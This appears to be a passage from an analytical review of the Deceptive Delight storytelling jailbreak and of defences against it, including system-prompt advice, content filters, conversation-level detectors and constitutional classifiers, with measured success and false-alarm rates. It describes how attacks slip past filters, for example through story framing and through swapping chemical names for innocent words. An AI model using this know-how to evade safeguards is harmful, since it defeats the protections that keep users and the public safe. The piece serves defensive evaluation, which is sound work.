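Reasoning does not protect models against all jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues designed an attack to exploit long reasoning, and it succeeded on every request they tried with Kimi K2 Thinking and on 94% with Claude 4 Sonnet. On GPT-5 mini, it succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high, so more reasoning did not clearly reduce the attack's success.

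Young suggests that earlier studies may have reached different conclusions about reasoning because they used different attacks, some general and some aimed at reasoning models. Deceptive Delight is a general attack, so a reasoning model would probably resist it better than the same model with reasoning off, particularly if it used the extra steps to consider the story's purpose.

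## Recommended defences and how they have fared

Chen and Lu end their article by advising developers to switch on content filters, write a more protective system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message) and keep testing. They did not measure the effect of any of these steps. They kept the filters off throughout and report no runs with a changed system prompt. They leave better safety training to future research. Circuit breakers, one attempt to make models more robust, did little against Crescendo.

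Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 makes three suggestions for the system prompt:

- **State which topics the model may discuss.** This looks most promising for a product with a narrow purpose. An airline's booking assistant has no reason to write stories about weddings, so it could decline the first message without recognising the restricted topic at all. A general chatbot can't do that, because its users do ask for stories.
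- **Repeat safety reminders, including before and after the user's input.** A reminder after the third message would be the last thing the model reads before it expands on the restricted topic, which might weaken the influence of the story.
- **Give the model a defined persona.** Chen and Lu's examples are a technical writer, a schoolteacher and a nutrition consultant. This may help less, since a schoolteacher could plausibly write a story too.

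Developers can easily keep testing against Deceptive Delight by rerunning its fixed sequence of prompts with new topics after every change to the model, the filter or the system prompt. Testing does not block attacks by itself.

### What a content filter has to catch

The advice on filters sits awkwardly with the rest of the article. Chen and Lu call filters a "robust secondary layer of defense", yet they also expect this technique to get past them, because filters are "more likely to be misled by the benign content". Both statements could be true, since a filter that catches some of the stories is better than none. But a second layer helps much less if it fails on the same stories as the first. If the attack gets harmful text out of the model with probability p, and the filters miss a share q of those successes, the success rate for the whole system is

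p × q.

Unit 42 measured p at 64.6%. Nobody has published q for Deceptive Delight, and using a value from another attack would only be a guess.

A filter that reads one message at a time may detect the first message, because it names the restricted topic, which messages in a Crescendo attack often don't. The second message is harder to detect because it asks for more detail on each topic and can look innocent on its own. A filter that reads the whole exchange can connect the second message to the first and recognise that part of the request concerns the restricted topic.

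Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define the general problem. Let g(tᵢ) be a risk score for turn i alone, and G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) a score that also uses the earlier turns. A turn-by-turn filter misses a harmful conversation that a filter with memory could catch when

max g(tᵢ) < τ, while max G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ,

where τ and θ are the levels at which the two filters step in. Deceptive Delight won't always meet the first condition. By the third turn, the model may be writing harmful detail in plain words, and a good output filter could catch that without any history.

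### Unit 42's filter tests

The nearest thing to a measurement of q comes from the Bad Likert Judge study. Unit 42 repeated that attack with every available filter switched on, for both prompts and replies, at the strongest setting. The article puts the average fall in the success rate at 89.2 "percentage points". That can't be right, because no model started above 87.6%. The figure can only be a relative cut, meaning that the filters removed 89.2% of the successes. The same cut would bring Deceptive Delight down to

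64.6% × (1 − 0.892) ≈ 7%,

which is close to the 5.8% for direct requests.

Filters may not stop nine in ten Deceptive Delight attacks. The scoring guide in a Bad Likert Judge attack describes harmful content, so it is probably easier for a filter to catch than a story that is mostly about a wedding. Storytelling prompts also worked more than half the time on the 17 chat products that Unit 42 attacked. Unit 42 couldn't see which filters those products used, but that success rate means they were not blocking nine in ten of these prompts.

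The Bad Likert Judge article also doesn't report how many harmless requests the strongest settings blocked. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* gives such figures for three unnamed cloud platforms in early 2025. The researchers put the same language model behind each platform's filters, chose the strictest settings, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before, all single messages.

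| Platform | Jailbreak prompts blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) | Harmful replies caught by the output filter (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 112 | 6 | 13 |
| 3 | 114 | 131 | 8 |

Platform 3 caught only two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked more than twenty times as many harmless prompts, including 95 maths questions. The article also lists 51 missed attacks for Platform 1, which leaves seven prompts unaccounted for.

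Of the 71 jailbreak prompts that the article lists as getting past an input filter, 59 used role play and two used storytelling. These counts don't show that filters handle stories well, because Unit 42 does not say how many of the 123 prompts used each kind of framing, and few may have used storytelling.

The last column comes from a separate run with the input filters off. The model refused 109 of the 123 prompts by itself, which left 14 harmful replies for the output filters. The filters missed some replies to requests for short stories about insider trading and stock manipulation, which were the closest thing in the test to Deceptive Delight. If each platform's output filters missed the same share of Deceptive Delight's successes, its success rate would fall to about 5% on Platform 2, 23% on Platform 1 and 28% on Platform 3. Fourteen replies are far too few to support a forecast, but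 these results show that the 7% estimate could easily be too low.

### How filters cope with unfamiliar attacks

Unit 42 took its 123 jailbreak prompts from a public collection, and filters may do better on such prompts than on new ones. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models (language models trained to filter content) on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly classified 91.0% of the prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting.

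Young reports a drop for the other models too, but some of those drops are misleading. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts and the new set only ten, so a filter that lets nearly everything through would score much worse on the new set even if it detected attacks equally well on both. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it detected just 21.8% of harmful prompts across the whole test, so it was poor on both sets. Qwen3Guard detected 82.0% of all the harmful prompts, so its drop on the new ones was real.

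Two of the ten models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it (in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses), and some of those answers contained the material the models should have blocked.

Young used only single messages. The new prompts also tended to avoid openly harmful words, whereas Deceptive Delight names its topic, so filters might detect it more easily. In March 2026, Unit 42's *Open, Closed and Broken* attacked four models with automatically reworded requests, and the weakest was a standalone content filter.

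Palo Alto Networks sells Prisma AIRS, a product that inspects prompts and replies, and advertises it in the same article. The company gains commercially if developers believe that models need outside protection and that their existing filters let harmful content through. Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found similar weaknesses, so the company is not the only source for them. But Unit 42 did not include Prisma AIRS in either filter comparison, so the results are not evidence that it works better.

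### Filters that read the whole conversation

Some filters, including Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, already accept a whole conversation. Mishra and colleagues tested small versions of both on 972 conversations with three user messages each, the length of a full Deceptive Delight attack. Qwen3Guard gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 99.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Llama Guard and 50% for guessing. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different collections, so Qwen3Guard may have picked up on differences in style. Llama Guard's result shows that access to the whole conversation isn't enough for a filter to reliably distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

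*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) isolates the effect of context better because it compares the same detector with and without the user's earlier messages. Including them raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.3%. Most of the gain came from harmless conversations, where false alarms fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. Missed attacks fell only from 6.3% to 4.2%. These percentages fit a test with 142 attacks, in which case the earlier messages helped the detector catch three more.

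Giving a detector more context can also make it worse at spotting attacks. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) extends GradSafe, a detector built for single prompts, to longer stretches of conversation. The detector was best at distinguishing attacks from realistic harmless chats when it read one user message at a time.

For detectors, training seems to matter more than how much of the conversation they see. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 14,038 conversations. A general-purpose Llama model caught 36.2% of the attacks when it saw only the last four turns, and 37.0% when it examined the full conversation from three angles and took a majority vote. The researchers' own detector, trained on 98,626 labelled conversations, caught 92.1% and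 wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. About half of the attacks in its training data used a disguise, such as a persona or a fictional scenario, which is encouraging for its chances against Deceptive Delight. However, the test contained many of the same kinds of attack as the training data, and the researchers work for Zscaler, another security company.

A false-alarm rate of 2.8% is also too high for blocking conversations automatically in a popular product. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 97% of flagged conversations would be harmless.

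Anthropic's researchers have greatly reduced the drawbacks of such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, red teamers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version stopped over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

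The second classifier read replies without the prompts that led to them, and attackers learned to exploit this. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attacks that made the model replace chemical names with innocent words, so that the reply looked harmless by itself. They responded with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction.

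| System | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifier with a cheaper first check | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs little extra compute because its first check reuses the protected model's own internal activations, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier. Saving compute is therefore no longer a strong reason to judge messages in isolation.

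The gain in security is less certain than the table suggests. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious jailbreaks, so finding two could be luck. The three systems that read the exchange had eight in 993,000 attempts combined, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. A real improvement is therefore likely, although the protected models and the rewards for attackers also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

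Neither Anthropic paper reports a test of Deceptive Delight, and these classifiers guard against only a small part of what Unit 42 tried. The exchange classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which would fall under Unit 42's "dangerous" category if its 40 topics included them. Working instructions for a nerve agent are just as harmful inside a story, but a filter for hate or violence would have to tell acceptable stories from harmful ones, and would probably block more harmless text.
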